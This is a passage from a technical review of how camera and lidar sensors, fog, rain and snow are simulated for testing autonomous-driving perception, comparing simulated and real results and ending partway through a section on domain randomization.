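- **LED flicker.** Many LED lamps pulse rapidly. A daytime exposure of 0.12 milliseconds can fall between two pulses, so a lit traffic light looks dark. None of the camera models above includes this, and *VisionSIM*'s interpolation would lose any pulse that falls between rendered frames.
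- **Wet roads.** A wet surface mirrors lamps and headlights, including some outside the picture. Ray tracing can compute this if the road material is right. Rasterizers approximate it. Gruyer and colleagues describe a driving simulator, Pro-SiVIC, that uses flat, cubic and cylindrical reflections.

Fog and drops on the lens need models of their own.

### How much the camera model matters

In 2022, *Camera simulation for robot simulation* concluded that noise could be ignored for its two applications, cone detection in a lab and labelling city scenes. That was reasonable for those images, whose estimated noise was less than half a brightness step, but it is little evidence that noise can be ignored in night driving. Colour mattered more than noise. The lab's real camera had a colour cast, and when a detector was trained on simulated images without the cast, its performance in simulation poorly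 predicted its performance on real images.

The newer *VisionSIM* simulated one dim, fast-moving scene with two sets of sensors and ran the same detector on images reconstructed from each. Detection failed with an ordinary camera plus an event camera, which records changes in brightness, but reached 90% confidence with a single-photon camera plus a motion sensor. This single case has no real counterpart, and the reconstruction software may account for part of the difference. *VisionSIM* separately compared simulated and real data for several types of sensor, including event and single-photon cameras. The single-photon camera's detection rate, for example, was 0.221 in simulation and 0.229 in reality. The paper reported no such comparison for ordinary cameras.

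*How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor* (2025) found that simulated event-camera data could not replace real data for traffic detection. The paper lists the lack of realistic noise among the differences for future work to examine, so it doesn't show how much that difference contributed to the result.

The clearest measurement comes from Mergaert, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *A 3D Simulator for Passive SPAD Imaging*. They trained networks to read digits using only simulated images from a single-photon camera, then tested them on real recordings of 64 printed digits at three very low light levels. They varied only the sensor model, keeping the scenes, network design and training procedure the same. Their full model includes dark counts (false detections without light), whose rate varies by pixel, and crosstalk, where a detection in one pixel triggers another in a neighbouring pixel.

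| Sensor model (digits correct out of 64) | Simulated, 0.15 lux | Real, 1.85 lux | Real, 0.40 lux | Real, 0.15 lux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |
| No crosstalk | 61 | 58 | 59 | 56 |
| Same dark-count rate in every pixel | 61 | 60 | 61 | 47 |
| Adapted from *VisionSIM* | 64 | 60 | 45 | 25 |
| Shot noise only | 61 | 55 | 44 | 24 |
| No dark counts | 61 | 55 | 40 | 21 |

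Every network scored between 60 and 64 on its own simulated images at every light level, so the simulated scores did not reveal which networks would do badly on real images. With shot noise only, reducing the light from 1.85 to 0.15 lux lowered the score by 3 digits in simulation and 31 in reality. With the full model, the score fell by 2 in both. The model adapted from *VisionSIM* did badly in the dark, probably because it has no separate dark counts. *VisionSIM* absorbs them into a factor that scales the brightness, which cannot create a false detection in a black pixel.

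Mergaert and colleagues trained a separate network for each light level, so this is not quite an invariance test. The sensor model also affected the training images, so a network trained on real images might react differently. Most cars do not carry single-photon cameras, though ordinary sensors also produce a signal in the dark.

Another experiment with the full model is closer to an invariance test because it used one network throughout. The network labelled the pixels of simple objects at 5 lux, first with the objects apart and then with one partly hiding another. Its score, the average overlap between predicted and true regions, fell from 94% to 52% in simulation and from 93% to 54% on real recordings. The network also confused the same shapes in both. However, only two real recordings showed partly hidden objects.

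## Simulated lidar: missing returns, intensity and noise

A lidar emits its own light, so street lamps and automatic exposure affect it far less than they affect a camera. Its readings still depend on how much of that light each surface reflects back, and most simulators ignore this.

If the reflection of an infrared pulse arrives after a time Δt, the distance is

d = cΔt / 2,

where c is the speed of light. The 2 is there because the light makes the trip twice. A timing error of one nanosecond moves the point by 15 cm.

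A simulator usually replaces the pulse with a ray, a line with no width that leaves the sensor in the laser's direction. It finds the first surface the ray meets and puts a point there. This method, called ray casting, can reproduce beam directions very precisely. In *LiDAR Signals for Robot Locomotion* (2026), the researchers recorded the sequence of beam angles from a real lidar and replayed it in simulation. But each simulated ray returned its nearest hit regardless of the surface's material, and a return was missing only if the ray hit nothing.

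### How much light comes back

Manivasagam, Bârsan and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Zero Domain Gap*, give the standard equation for the power that reaches the receiver:

P_r = P_t D_r² η_atm η_sys σ / (4π R⁴ β_t²)

Here P_t is the transmitted power, D_r the diameter of the receiver's aperture, R the distance and β_t the angle over which the beam spreads. The two η terms account for losses in the air and in the sensor, and η_atm is close to 1 in clear air. The cross-section σ depends on the target's size, reflectivity and angle to the beam. The lidar reports a point only if P_r stands out enough from the background light.

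The R⁴ looks severe, but σ also depends on distance when the surface is wider than the beam, because the beam lights a larger patch farther away. For a matt surface σ = π R² β_t² ρ cos θ, where ρ is the fraction of light reflected at the laser's wavelength and θ is the angle between the beam and a line perpendicular to the surface. Substituting this gives

P_r = P_t D_r² η_atm η_sys ρ cos θ / (4R²).

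The maximum range at which the lidar can detect a surface therefore grows with the square root of ρ cos θ. Suppose 250 m is the maximum range for a surface that faces the lidar and reflects 10% of the light. For a surface that reflects 2%, the maximum range falls to 112 m, or to 47 m if the surface is also tilted by 80 degrees. Changing a coat's material changes ρ, which a plain ray caster does not model.

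### What a cast ray leaves out

Dark, tilted or transparent surfaces often produce no lidar point. *Using 3-D LiDAR Data for Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) reports holes in the lidar images of people in much darker clothes, even close to the robot. When one participant wore a high-reflectivity vest over black cotton, the lidar detected only the vest. The CARLA simulator can also drop points, but *Learning to Simulate Realistic LiDARs* (Guillard, Vemprala and colleagues, 2022) notes that it does so at random, regardless of material.

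According to *NIDAR* (2026), simulators built on graphics engines still omit each point's intensity (its brightness value) or approximate it with simple rules. Isaac Sim does simulate missing returns on transparent objects.

One pulse can produce several echoes, for example when part of it bounces off a window and the rest continues to the seat behind. *Detection and Utilization of Reflections in LiDAR Scans Through Plane Optimization* (2024) describes how the return from glass peaks when the beam hits it squarely and weakens rapidly as the angle changes. Edges can also split a pulse. A beam that spreads by 3 milliradians is about 15 cm wide at 50 m. It can land partly on a pedestrian's shoulder and partly on the wall behind, whereas a ray with no width can hit only one of them.

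Retroreflectors cause the opposite problem by returning too much light. The excess spills into neighbouring detector pixels and creates points where there is no object, an effect called blooming or glare. *Ghosts in the Point Clouds* (2026) tested a real single-photon lidar and found that even a retroreflector one pixel wide caused some glare in adjacent pixels. Larger retroreflectors caused more. Their visible colour (yellow, red, orange or white) made a negligible difference, though the researchers did not run a systematic comparison.

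Strong returns can also make a surface seem closer than it is. After a single-photon detector registers a photon, it cannot register another for a few nanoseconds. When many photons return at once, it registers the early ones and misses the later ones. This is one cause of the range-walk error that a simulated repainting does not reproduce.

A spinning lidar takes about 100 milliseconds to scan its surroundings. A car travelling at 30 m/s covers 3 m in that time, so it may appear stretched or squashed. Software can correct for the lidar's own movement, but not for the movement of other vehicles. Many simulators freeze the scene during the sweep, so they don't reproduce this distortion.

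### Why Gaussian noise is a poor substitute

A common way to make ray-cast points look less perfect is to shift each one along its ray by a random amount from a Gaussian distribution. The real error of point i is better described as

e_i = b_i + ε_i,

where ε_i is random jitter and b_i is a bias that depends on the material, distance and angle. The usual shortcut keeps ε_i and drops b_i.

Independent jitter averages out. With a standard deviation of 2 cm, the average position of 100 points on a flat surface is off by only about 2 mm. A 5 cm bias shared by all 100 points remains after averaging, and if it affects only the reflective strips on a coat, the strips appear to float in front of the wearer. Gaussian jitter also cannot remove the returns from a patch of black cotton or create a phantom obstacle. Because simulators normally apply the same jitter to every material, swapping one coat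 for another of the same shape does not change the jitter.

### Learning which returns go missing

*LiDARsim* (Manivasagam, Wang and colleagues, 2020) was an early step beyond plain ray casting. The researchers built a library of streets and more than 25,000 vehicles and other rigid objects from real lidar scans, which they collected by driving through several cities. Ray casting in these scenes produced about 10% more points than the real lidar recorded. They then trained a neural network to predict which rays would not return, using inputs such as distance, angle and the intensity recorded when the surface was scanned.

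To measure how much this helped, they trained vehicle detectors on 100,000 frames of each kind of data and tested them all on real scans:

| Training data | Average precision on real scans (%) |
|---|---|
| Real | 75.2 |
| Simulated, with exactly the returns the real lidar missed removed | 72.3 |
| Simulated, with missing returns predicted by the network | 71.6 |
| Simulated, with 10% of points removed at random | 69.4 |
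| Simulated, with no points removed | 69.2 |

Average precision reflects both how many vehicles a detector finds and how many false detections it makes. Removing the right number of points but in the wrong places barely improved it. Vehicle shape mattered more than missing returns. Replacing the scanned vehicles with 140 artist-made models lowered average precision from 71.6 to 65.9.

These results are about training, though, and a simulator can produce useful training data without being a reliable test. A smaller experiment in the same paper tests transfer more directly. A detector trained only on real data scored 75.2 on real scans and 77.9 on simulated versions of the same scenes. But the real and simulated results agreed on only 86.5% of the labelled vehicles, so about one in seven was found in one version and missed in the other. The two scores were close partly because errors in opposite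 directions cancelled.

### Which effects change what the car does

*Towards Zero Domain Gap* (2023) followed this up with paired real and simulated scenes. Manivasagam and colleagues at the self-driving company Waabi recorded twenty 20-second drives on a California highway with three spinning lidars and rebuilt each drive in simulation. They ran the same driving software on both versions, then used the real point clouds to correct one fault of the simulation at a time.

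They scored the detections on simulated data against those on real data, which they treated as correct, so an agreement of 1 means identical output. They also compared where the software planned for the car to be five seconds later.

| Correction to the simulated points | Detection agreement | Difference in plan (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 3.22 |
| Remove points that the real lidar missed | 0.75 | 3.30 |
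| Add the real multiple echoes | 0.79 | 2.71 |
| Add real points absent from the simulation | 0.81 | 3.21 |
| Correct the distances | 0.88 | 1.80 |
| Correct the distances and remove missed points | 0.93 | 0.92 |

Multiple echoes made up about 5% of the points but noticeably improved the plan. The uncorrected simulation already included the movement of other vehicles during the sweep. When the researchers froze those vehicles, agreement fell from 0.77 to 0.49, a larger change than any correction in the table produced.

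Removing the missed points on its own made agreement slightly worse, but removing them after the distances were corrected improved it. Making one effect more realistic therefore does not always bring a simulator closer to reality, because two errors may have been partly offsetting each other.

The corrected distances account for sensor noise, wrongly shaped vehicles and pulses that should have passed through a window, so the study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from material alone. The corrections also require a real recording of the scene, so they show how much an effect matters but not how to simulate it for a coat that nobody has scanned.

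*Supplementary Material for Towards Zero Domain Gap* (2023) reports the results by distance. Without corrections, agreement was 0.95 within 40 m but 0.35 between 150 and 200 m. Two other versions of the driving software showed similar trends. All the drives were in ordinary weather, and the main system's detector had been trained partly on simulated data, which may have narrowed the gap.

### A matched race track

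In *Quantifying the LiDAR Sim-to-Real Domain Shift*, Huch, Scalerandi and colleagues (2023) used recordings from an autonomous race in Las Vegas. They replayed the cars' recorded positions in a simulator to produce 32,951 matched pairs of real and simulated point clouds, and selected 6,000 pairs for training and testing. They also made two more simulated sets, one with 2 cm of Gaussian noise and one with 20% of the points removed at random. The table gives the average precision of the PointRCNN detector, averaged over five training runs. A second detector gave consistent results.

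| Trained on | Real | Simulated | Simulated, 2 cm noise | Simulated, 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 52.0 | 62.5 | 52.3 | 58.2 |
| Simulated | 38.2 | 96.8 | 88.5 | 96.3 |
| Simulated, 2 cm noise | 41.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 96.2 |
| Simulated, 20% removed | 37.6 | 96.8 | 86.4 | 95.9 |

Huch and colleagues emphasise the first column, where training on simulated instead of real data lowers performance by about 14 points. The first row matters more to a tester. The detector trained on real data performed 10.5 points better in simulation than in reality, so the simulation was too easy.

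Adding 2 cm of Gaussian noise brought its simulated score to 52.3, almost exactly the real 52.0. I would not rely on this match as evidence for Gaussian noise, because the scores differed more under a looser definition of a correct box, at 77.3 in noisy simulation and 74.3 in reality.

The real labels were also imprecise, by about 0.8 m in one frame, which lowers the score on real data for reasons unrelated to the lidar. At long range, the real cars became shapeless clouds of points, while the simulated cars with added noise were still recognisable.

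### Learned lidar models since then

Later work has mostly tried to learn intensity and missing returns from real data. Guillard and colleagues trained a network to predict both from a camera image. It learned to predict frequent missing returns from windows and high intensity from licence plates. *DRUM* (2026) uses a diffusion model, a type of generative network, to add both effects to simulated scans. A simpler diffusion method produced realistic intensity but altered the vehicles and buildings, which DRUM preserved much better. Such alterations would invalidate an invariance test.

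Learned models make surface colour harder to test. If a network predicts lidar intensity from a colour image, repainting a virtual car changes the simulated lidar data according to whatever colours and intensities occurred together in training, whereas a real lidar responds to reflectance at its own infrared wavelength. *Cyclops* (2026), which attempts the reverse task of predicting colour from lidar data, faces the same ambiguity because materials that look different can have nearly identical lidar reflectance. According to *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026), physics-based models often miss the quirks of a particular sensor, while learned models usually lack physical constraints and may fail in conditions absent from their training data.

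### Two recent checks on simulated lidar

Degenstein, Spengler and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight Method for Validating Simulated LiDAR Configurations Based on Point Density*, describe a simple check. A pedestrian or car moves away from a stationary lidar, and the tester counts the points on it at each distance. With r_i real points and s_i simulated points in the i-th one-metre interval, averaged over frames, the score is

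DSS = max(0, 1 − average of |s_i − r_i| / r_i).

One study compared a real 128-beam lidar with three set-ups in CARLA. The set-up that copied the main figures from the datasheet scored 0.213 for the pedestrian and 0.267 for the car, because CARLA spaces the beams evenly while the real lidar concentrates them near the horizon. Entering the real beam angles raised the scores to 0.559 and 0.709. At 0.559, the simulated count was still wrong by 44% on average.

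The check takes little effort and catches a badly configured lidar before anyone runs a perception network. It cannot validate intensity, noise or the positions of points within the box, and each result comes from a single run. A good score for one outfit also provides no evidence about another. Repeating the real recording with a pedestrian in black cotton would show whether the simulator loses points when the real lidar does.

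*VisionSIM* models one sensor in more detail, using a digital twin of a commercial single-photon lidar (a simulated copy calibrated to that particular device). Its developers estimated the lidar's pulse shape from scans of a black tarpaulin and measured its glare by shining an infrared torch at 49 positions on the receiver. They then scanned a retroreflective stop sign in front of the tarpaulin. Modelling the pulse shape, the detector's blind time and the glare reduced the root-mean-square depth error by about 1.53 m, and the twin reproduced the ghost points around the sign.

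This is good evidence that the sensor model can reproduce these faults when the surfaces have the right brightness. But the developers set the brightness of the sign and tarpaulin by hand, so the experiment does not show that the twin could predict the effect of a new material. The experiment also covers only one device and one validation scene, and the developers did not compare a detector's output on the real and simulated points.

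### Which lidar invariance tests can be trusted

Testing invariance to surface colour in a plain ray caster is uninformative, because the simulated returns depend only on geometry. Adding intensity makes the test useful only if the simulator stores each material's infrared reflectance, which an ordinary colour texture does not contain. The best paired studies provide little evidence on this, since neither *Towards Zero Domain Gap* nor Huch and colleagues used intensity as a detector input.

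Clothing tests in simulation are partly meaningful, because ray casting can show how a long coat or a large hood changes a pedestrian's outline. However, it doesn't reproduce the missing returns from black cotton or the glare from a reflective jacket, which are the changes most likely to make a detector miss someone.

Sensor-noise tests usually increase the Gaussian jitter, so they measure little besides tolerance to jitter. The detector that Huch and colleagues trained on noisy simulated data would pass such a test easily, since it scored 96.6 without noise and 96.4 with it, but it scored 41.6 on real scans.

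## Simulated fog, rain and snow

The camera and lidar models described so far assume clear air. Fog, rain and snow put water or ice between the sensor and the scene, which blocks some of the light and scatters other light into the sensor. Both effects depend on distance, so a simulator needs the distance to each surface as an input.

### Fog in front of a camera

The usual fog model for cameras is

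I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = e^(−βd).

Here J is the brightness of a surface in clear air, d is its distance, A is the brightness of the fog and I is the brightness the camera receives. The extinction coefficient β describes how quickly the droplets remove light, and t is the share of light that gets through, so the surface fades into the fog as t falls.

Visibility is the distance at which 5% of a beam's light remains, or about 3/β. At 50 m visibility, β is therefore about 0.06 per metre. For a pedestrian 30 m away, t = e^(−1.8) = 0.165, so about 17% of the light reaches the camera. The difference in brightness between the pedestrian's coat and a wall right behind it also falls to about 17% of its value in clear air. The formula applies to amounts of light, so applying it to a tone-mapped picture gives the wrong contrast.

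The formula treats scattered light as lost and replaces it with an even grey. In real fog, some of that light still reaches the camera from a slightly different direction, blurring edges and putting halos around lamps. *SWEET* (Ben-Daoued, Duthon and Bernardin, 2023) compared the formula, at 20 m visibility, with a simulator that follows millions of random light paths between droplets. In a daytime street scene, two pedestrians were partly visible with the formula but invisible in the simulator's image. Outside town, a car ahead was visible in the simulator's image but vanished with the formula. At night, the formula almost erased a street lamp. If the simulator is right, testing with the formula can make a vision system look too reliable in some scenes and not reliable enough in others.

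The simulator reproduces the soft edges in a real photograph of a foggy French motorway. But the photograph shows a different scene, at 156 m visibility, and the simulated surfaces had no texture, so the match is better evidence that the blur is realistic than that the contrast is. *A Comparative Review of the SWEET Simulator* (2024) compares the simulator's fog with that of other simulators. This can reveal programming errors, but not a physical effect that all the simulators omit.

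### Fog in a lidar scan

A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so the return from a target at distance R falls by a factor of e^(−2βR). At 50 m visibility:

| Distance | Light reaching a camera | Lidar return compared with clear air |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 55% | 30% |
| 30 m | 17% | 2.7% |
| 50 m | 5% | 0.25% |

This loss adds to the usual weakening with distance. In clear air, the lidar from the earlier example detects a surface reflecting 10% of its light at up to 250 m and one reflecting 2% at up to 112 m. In this fog, these ranges fall to about 33 m and 25 m. A dark coat that reduces the range by 138 m in clear air reduces it by about 8 m in fog, so a clothing test in clear air is weak evidence of how clothing affects detection in fog.

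The droplets also reflect light back to the sensor. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, calculate the echoes from the fog and the target for each pulse and keep the stronger one. If the fog's echo is stronger, the lidar records a point in mid-air and misses the target. In one of their examples, this hides a solid object 30 m away.

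False points therefore depend on the scene as well as the fog. In a real scan that Hahner and colleagues show, many appeared on the open side of the road and few on the side with a hill, where the pulses soon hit something solid. A simulator that scatters false points evenly around the car would not reproduce this pattern.

Visibility does not fully describe a fog. Gruyer and colleagues show that two fogs with the same visibility but different droplet sizes can weaken light differently, and the difference depends on the wavelength. Meteorologists define visibility for visible light, but lidars work in the infrared.

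### Rain, spray and wet roads

An average raindrop is about 1 mm across and an average fog droplet about 0.01 mm, according to *A Methodology to Model the Rain and Fog Effect* (Haider, Pigniczki and colleagues, 2023). A cubic metre of fog holds about a thousand times as many drops as a cubic metre of rain. Rain usually blocks less light than fog, but individual raindrops can show up in lidar data.

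In a camera image, a falling drop becomes a streak whose length depends on the exposure time. Haider and colleagues give the fall speed of a drop as 3.78 D^0.67 metres per second, where D is its diameter in millimetres. A 2 mm drop falls at 6 m/s, so it moves 0.7 mm during a bright daytime exposure of 0.12 milliseconds and 19 cm during a night exposure of 31 milliseconds. A rain effect with fixed-length streaks is therefore wrong for at least one of these cases.

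Gruyer and colleagues describe a rain simulator that uses a lens with a realistic depth of field, because an ideal pinhole camera would show every drop in sharp focus. The simulator gives all drops the same brightness, close to that of the sky, since a drop gathers light from a very wide angle. This assumption is reasonable by day but probably fails at night, when headlights may be the main light on the drops.

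*SCOPE* (2024), a synthetic dataset for cameras and lidar, includes both rain streaks and drops on the windscreen or lens. These affect a network differently because a streak is gone by the next frame, while a drop on the glass can distort the same part of the image for seconds.

Wet roads affect both cameras and lidar. In camera images, they mirror lamps and headlights and reduce the contrast of road markings. They also reflect lidar pulses away from the car, so part of the road surface disappears from the scan. *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2022) reports that wetness was the main cause of missing road points in recorded bad weather. A simulator that adds drops to the air but leaves the road dry omits these effects.

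Spray is harder to model than rain. It hangs behind vehicles and moves with them, so it may appear in lidar data as a solid object attached to a lorry. Raising the rain rate evenly across the scene does not reproduce spray.

### Snow in the air and on the ground

For each lidar beam, the snowfall model from 2022 works out which snowflakes lie in its path and what fraction of the beam each one blocks. A flake's echo is proportional to

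ρ · φ / R²,

where ρ is its reflectivity, φ the fraction of the beam it blocks and R its distance. Suppose a flake with a reflectivity of 0.9 blocks 1% of a beam at 5 m, and the rest of the beam hits a coat with a reflectivity of 0.1 at 50 m. The flake's echo is about nine times as strong as the coat's. A lidar that reports only the strongest echo will miss the coat.

Fallen snow changes the scene itself by covering lane markings and kerbs, altering the shape of the roadside and putting a white background behind pedestrians dressed in white. The 2022 model simulates falling snow and wet ground but not snow lying on the ground. Snow that hides a lane marking also destroys the information a lane detector needs, so the tester should not require an unchanged output.

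### Three ways to add weather

The simplest method is to apply a filter to a finished image. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) tested driving networks with 32 kinds of image change, including fog, snow and frosted glass. They increased each effect until they could no longer understand the scene, stepped back one level to set the maximum, and divided the range below it into five equal steps. The filters exposed many failures, but "fog, level 3" does not correspond to a visibility in metres, so nobody can tell whether it lies inside an operational design domain. A filter that lowers contrast by the same amount at every distance is also unlike real fog. When visibility is 50 m, fog lets through 55% of the light from an object 10 m away and 5% from one 50 m away.

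A second method uses physics to alter recorded data, as both models by Hahner and colleagues do with real lidar scans. This suits invariance tests well because the original and altered scans show the same street, and only the weather is simulated. But the street stays as it was on a clear day unless the model changes it too. Haider and colleagues add that light scattered back by drops raises the background noise in the detector, which can hide dark targets close to the lidar. Adding false points to a finished scan does not reproduce this noise.

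The third method is to simulate the whole scene, so that the tester can wet the road, dim the sky and change the traffic. This gives the tester the most control, but the result depends on every material and sensor model in the simulator. Neural networks can also turn a clear image into a rainy one, though they may change other things in the image.

### Checks in fog and rain chambers

Real weather is hard to repeat, so researchers often validate models of fog and rain in chambers where nozzles produce them. Haider and colleagues built a detailed model of a commercial lidar and compared it with the real device at a rain facility in Japan and in artificial fog in Germany. The targets were plates that reflected 3% or 10% of the light, placed up to about 20 m away. Rain rates ranged from 16 to 98 mm/h.

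| Average error of the simulation | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening of the signal | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 4.3% | 15.7% |
| Share of points on the target still detected | 2.1% | 7.5% |
| Rate of false points | 14.7% | 48.2% |

The model predicted fairly well whether the lidar would still detect the plate. Rain was an easy test of this, because the real lidar reliably detected even the dark plate at 20 m in the heaviest downpour. The model's predictions of false points in fog were off by almost half on average. Passing a simulated test for missed targets would therefore be more trustworthy than passing one for phantom obstacles.

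The first two rain figures use drop sizes measured in the facility. When the researchers used a standard textbook distribution for the same rain rates, the error in signal weakening rose from 16.2% to 31.6%. They had no droplet measurements for the fog, which may explain part of the larger error there.

Chambers also make false points easier to count. On the road, telling by hand whether a lidar point came from a raindrop or a real surface is often impractical, according to *Survey on LiDAR Perception in Adverse Weather Conditions* (2023). *CNN-based Lidar Point Cloud De-Noising in Adverse Weather* (2019) avoided this problem at PAVIN, a chamber run by the French agency Cerema, by first recording the same scenes without fog or rain. It then attributed any point that differed from this reference to the weather. The number of false points closely tracked the visibility and the rain rate.

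That study also found that the total number of points stayed the same, with false points replacing real ones. This result may be specific to chambers, whose walls give most beams something solid to hit nearby. On an open road, many beams hit nothing. Hahner and colleagues saw the most fog noise in these open directions, so tests in a small chamber may miss the worst case.

### How closely chamber fog resembles natural fog

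Duthon, Colomb and Bernardin compared PAVIN's fog with natural fog in *Fog Classification by Their Droplet Size Distributions* (2020). The chamber makes fog with small droplets from tap water and fog with some larger droplets from demineralised water. They kept 4,970 droplet size distributions after discarding unreliable measurements. Both kinds of fog fell within the range of natural radiation fog, which forms over land at night or in the early morning.

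The match has limits:

- The chamber's droplets are small and very numerous, closer to fog in polluted air. Natural fog near Paris, measured with the same type of instrument, had slightly larger droplets on average.
- The researchers found no natural measurements for visibilities of 10 to 100 m, the range in which many chamber tests take place. For the densest fog, the resemblance is therefore untested.
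- The results do not cover advection fog, which forms when warm, moist air moves over a colder surface and has larger droplets. The instrument could not measure droplets above 17 micrometres, and in a standard model of advection fog the smaller ones account for less than 10% of the lost light.

Natural fog also changes as it forms and clears. *Experimental study on the evolution of droplet size distribution* (Mazoyer, Burnet and Denjean, 2022) describes this process as poorly understood, and *Measurement report* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still calls the understanding insufficient. A simulation's match to one chamber fog is therefore weak evidence that it matches natural fog from formation to clearing.

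PAVIN's length of about 30 m is also a problem, because dense fog at short range cannot substitute for light fog at long range. For a pedestrian 30 m away in 50 m visibility and one 120 m away in 200 m visibility, βd is 1.8 and 17% of the light gets through. But the nearer pedestrian looks four times as tall to the camera and returns 16 times as much light to the lidar. The denser fog also scatters more light back from close to the sensor.

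Larger test sites avoid some of these problems. *LIBRE* (2020) used a Japanese chamber with fog along a 200 m track, but its lidars detected "rain pillars" beneath the nozzles, which natural rain does not have. *REHEARSE-3D* (2025) uses recordings from an outdoor track with sprinklers and targets at 10 to 112 m. The researchers measured drop sizes, wind and visibility, so others can reproduce the conditions in a simulator.

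### Checks against recorded weather

*Measuring the Influence of Environmental Conditions on Automotive Lidar Sensors* (Linnhoff, Hofrichter and colleagues, 2022) describes six months of measurements from three lidars on a German airfield, taken alongside weather instruments. The lidars responded very differently to the same conditions. In fog, the Blickfeld lidar began to produce false points when visibility fell below 2,500 m and the Ouster lidar below 800 m, while the Velodyne lidar produced almost none. In the heaviest rain, more than one in five Blickfeld beams produced a false point. For the Velodyne, the typical figure never exceeded about one in 670.

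The fog physics was the same for all three lidars, so most of the difference probably comes from how each one processes its signal. Knowing the maker doesn't reliably predict how a lidar behaves either, since the real foggy scans that Hahner and colleagues used came from another Velodyne model and are full of false points. A weather model validated on one lidar therefore needs a new check before anyone uses it for another.

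Results varied even more in snow. The number of false points was about 100 times the snowfall rate on one day and less than five times on another. Linnhoff and colleagues suggest that the type of snow differed, or that snow on a sensor's cover weakened its signal. A simulator setting that specifies only the snowfall rate, such as "snowfall, 1 mm/h", cannot represent both days.

Outdoor reference measurements are imprecise too. The fog instrument reported one average per minute and pointed away from the lidars. Rain intensity can change much faster than that. In one recording, it rose from 4 to over 10 mm/h and fell back within 20 seconds.

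Hahner and colleagues tested their simulated fog indirectly, by training car detectors on it and running them on real scans. In real dense fog, all five detectors scored 1.0 to 4.6 points of average precision higher than versions trained only in clear weather. Those clear-weather versions scored 31 to 39 points lower in dense fog than in clear conditions, though on different scenes. The simulated fog evidently shares something useful with real fog, but imperfect simulations can also make good training data. Testing whether scores on synthetic weather predict scores on real weather requires a direct comparison, such as those using ACDC, a dataset of real driving images in bad conditions.

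### What real weather changes together

Rain usually changes more than the air. Clouds darken the scene, the road becomes reflective, and drivers slow down and switch on their lights. Pedestrians put up hoods and umbrellas. Water and dirt collect on windscreens and sensor covers. Fog often comes with weak morning light. Snow often hides kerbs, and pedestrians often wear thick coats in it.

A test that adds only falling drops checks invariance to drops in the air, which is much narrower than invariance to rain. A network might detect pedestrians despite streaks, a wet road or a dark hood alone, but miss a hooded pedestrian whose outline merges with reflections on the wet road. The track tests of automatic braking found this kind of interaction between only two factors, clothing and street lighting.

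Most of the validations above are similarly narrow. Linnhoff and colleagues built a roof over their lidars to keep the covers dry, and they left the road surface out of their analysis. Haider and colleagues used flat plates. These choices were sensible for isolating the effect of the air, but they leave the effects of wet covers and wet roads untested.

To make a claim about rain, a tester has to vary the factors together as well as one at a time. Five factors at three levels each give 243 combinations per scene, and many of them, such as heavy rain on a dry road, hardly ever occur. Recorded weather can show which combinations are common and therefore worth simulating first.

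## Domain randomization as training method and as test method

Testing every combination of factors soon becomes impractical. Ten factors at three levels each give 59,049 combinations per scene. Domain randomization draws the settings at random instead. Engineers mostly use it to train networks, but the same scene generator can also produce tests.

### The procedure

1. Choose the irrelevant factors and a range for each, such as the height of the sun from 0 to 60 degrees.
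2. Draw a scene, and a value for every factor, at random. Most users draw uniformly, so that every value in the range is equally likely.
3. Render the image or lidar scan. The simulator supplies the right answer.
4. In training, adjust the network towards the right answer and go back to step 2, often hundreds of thousands of times. In testing, leave the network alone and count its errors.

To test invariance, the tester changes step 2 by sampling the scene once and the factor twice, so that the two images differ only in that factor.

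In the notation used earlier, training searches for the network f with the smallest average loss

E[ loss( f(R_sim(s, n)), y ) ],

where the average runs over random scenes s and random values of the irrelevant factor n, and y is the right answer. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) explains why this encourages invariance: if y does not depend on n, the network does best by ignoring n. Where the factor destroys information, as dense fog does, the same training teaches the network to guess.

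### The coverage condition

The idea behind the method comes from Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. They suggest that with enough variety in the simulator, the real world may look to the network like another variation.

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, write the aim as

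supp(p_real) ⊆ supp(p_DR).

The randomized simulator should be able to produce every input that can occur in reality. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, assume something similar, that the real environment is one of the simulator's possible settings. Under that and some further conditions, they prove that a robot controller trained without any real data performs almost as well as the ideal one. The proof requires a controller with memory, which can work out which environment it is in, whereas a detector that sees one image at a time cannot.

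The condition that real data must match one of the simulator's random variations is too strict if taken literally. Real data only has to fall within what the network learned to handle from that variation. Tobin and colleagues covered their virtual objects in plain colours, gradients and checks, which could never produce a real webcam picture, and the network still worked on real pictures.

Requiring the range to contain the true value is also too weak a condition. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that such a range is of little use if the distribution puts almost no probability near that value. A network that sees one wet road at night in 100,000 images will learn very little from it. An effect that the simulator doesn't model, such as the missing lidar returns from black cotton, has zero probability.

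Engineers often choose randomization ranges by judgement. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a robot with 920 lighting conditions and 957 textures, and acknowledges that its ranges "were not extensively tuned". *Can Synthetic Data Overcome the Generalization Limits* (2026) argues that hand-picked ranges carry no information about how a given renderer differs from a given camera, and instead fits the ranges to unlabelled real images.

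### The founding results

Tobin and colleagues trained networks to locate simple shapes, such as cones and cubes, on a table. They randomized the textures, lights, camera position and clutter, then tested on 480 real webcam images. The average error was about 1.5 cm, accurate enough for a robot to pick up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. Accuracy fell sharply when they trained with fewer than 1,000 textures.

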